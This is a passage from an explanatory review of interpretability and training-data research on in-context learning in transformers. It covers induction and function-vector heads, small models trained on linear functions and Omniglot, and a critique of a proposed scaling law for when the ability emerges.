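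They say their result agrees with a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads in the earlier study. But Yin and Steinhardt found little direct overlap between the top heads of each kind, at most 15%, though the two scores were correlated.

The learning score is high for any head that favours the correct label, whether the model learned the link between a cheerful review and "positive" from the demonstrations or from training. This weakness matters for the dispute because, with ordinary labels, a learning head could hold task skill acquired in training. The team tested the heads with altered demonstrations and reports that the two kinds of head could be separated. Its models had 3 to 34 billion parameters, and most of the results come from Llama 3 8B, so the study provides more evidence about where the two functions are located in a model than about how they grow with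 model size.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can also train a small model only on in-context learning and see how well it does. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-3 model. Each training prompt used a new linear function of 20 numbers. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for the next input without being shown the function's coefficients.

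With 20 examples, least squares, the standard statistical method, recovers the coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, and it fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples. The transformer could not have done this by memorising functions, because using the closest of the 32 million it saw in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

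Similar training also worked for decision trees and small neural networks. This is task learning by a strict standard, since each test function was new, although the general family was familiar. In the numerical test from Jerry Wei and colleagues, PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B at inferring hidden coefficients. But a model tens of thousands of times smaller than PaLM-540B can learn linear functions from a prompt when trained to do so, so the large model's difficulty is more likely to come from its training than from its size.

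Garg and colleagues report that, in their small experiments, models with more capacity still did significantly better and could handle functions of more inputs.

Ordinary text does not consist of such prompts, so something else must make language models learn from context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which features of the training data produce the ability. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by one for the model to label. A character kept its label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or find it in the sequence.

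The test used characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned afresh in every sequence, so the model could only succeed by using the context. Models learned to do this when the training data was "bursty", meaning the same character appeared several times in one sequence, and when there were many rare characters. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Words in natural text have the same two properties. For example, a rare name can be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that a three-parameter mathematical model of how induction heads form also learns under these conditions.

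In most of these experiments, models either learned from context or memorised, but did not do both well. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found in natural language. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs failed to learn from context on the same data, even with the same number of parameters.

In some runs, models of fixed size used the context at first but shifted towards memorised labels as training continued. A model that fails to use demonstrations may therefore have had the ability earlier in training and replaced it with something that predicted the training data better.

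These experiments show that training data can determine whether a model of a given size learns from context. They do not explain the GPT-3 trend on their own, because all eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same mixture of text. Size may matter because a language model has to fit grammar, facts and the use of context into the same weights, and a larger model has room for more of each. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modestly sized models trained only on eight-token texts beat their largest model trained on longer texts at predicting the very first tokens, presumably because the smaller models could use all their capacity for that task.

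### A claimed law for when the ability appears

In *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning*, Mehta and Gupta (2025) propose a theory in which error falls as a power of model size N, with the exponent 1/(2(h + 1)), where h is the number of levels of structure in the task. They claim that in-context learning emerges sharply at a critical size proportional to (k × h)^(2(h + 1)), where k is the number of demonstrations. Such a law would strongly support the acquisition view.

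They tested it on linear functions and decision trees and reported exponents within 5% of the theory. The table compares their published figures with the values their formula gives.

| Task | h | Exponent from the formula | Exponent listed as theory | Measured exponent | Measured critical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 80,000 |
| Sparse linear functions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 | not given |
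| Decision trees | 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 300,000 |
| Decision trees | 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2 million |
| Decision trees | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 15 million |

The "theory" column follows from the formula only for the simplest task, and the measured exponents are up to about twice what the formula predicts. The critical sizes fit even worse. With ten demonstrations, the formula predicts that moving from two levels to three multiplies the critical size by about 10,000, but the measured factor is about 7. For linear functions, where h is zero, the formula gives a critical size of zero.

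Mehta and Gupta also define size as depth times width, but a transformer's parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of the width. One of their networks with "2 million parameters" has 64 layers and a width of 31,250. An ordinary transformer of those dimensions would have about 750 billion parameters, and the widest model in their stated set-up had a width of only 1,024. Their results therefore give no reliable evidence of a critical size, even for artificial tasks, and none of their tests used language models.

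### What an induction head can match

The same kind of head may not be able to do the same work in a small model as in a large one. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences, as induction heads do, but also did much more. Given sentences in English, French and German, one of them attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the next word of the translation.

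Another head handled a task much like the tests with arbitrary labels. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and gave the pair a number, such as "June lion: 0", "January kiwi: 1", "purple frog: 2" and "blue cherry: 3". To predict the number on a new line, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the new line but belonged to a different category.

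As in the Dursley example, the model finds an earlier match and copies what came after it. But it can match "April frog" with "March snake" only if it already represents April and March as months and frogs and snakes as animals. A two-layer model may have the copying circuit and still fail because its representations of words are too poor to capture the similarity between the two lines. Better representations could therefore make larger models better at learning arbitrary labels, even if the copying mechanism stayed the same.

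Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and they had no results from removing heads in their full-scale models. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones. They also say that large models may have other combinations of heads that small models don't have room for. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied three years later may be one such combination.
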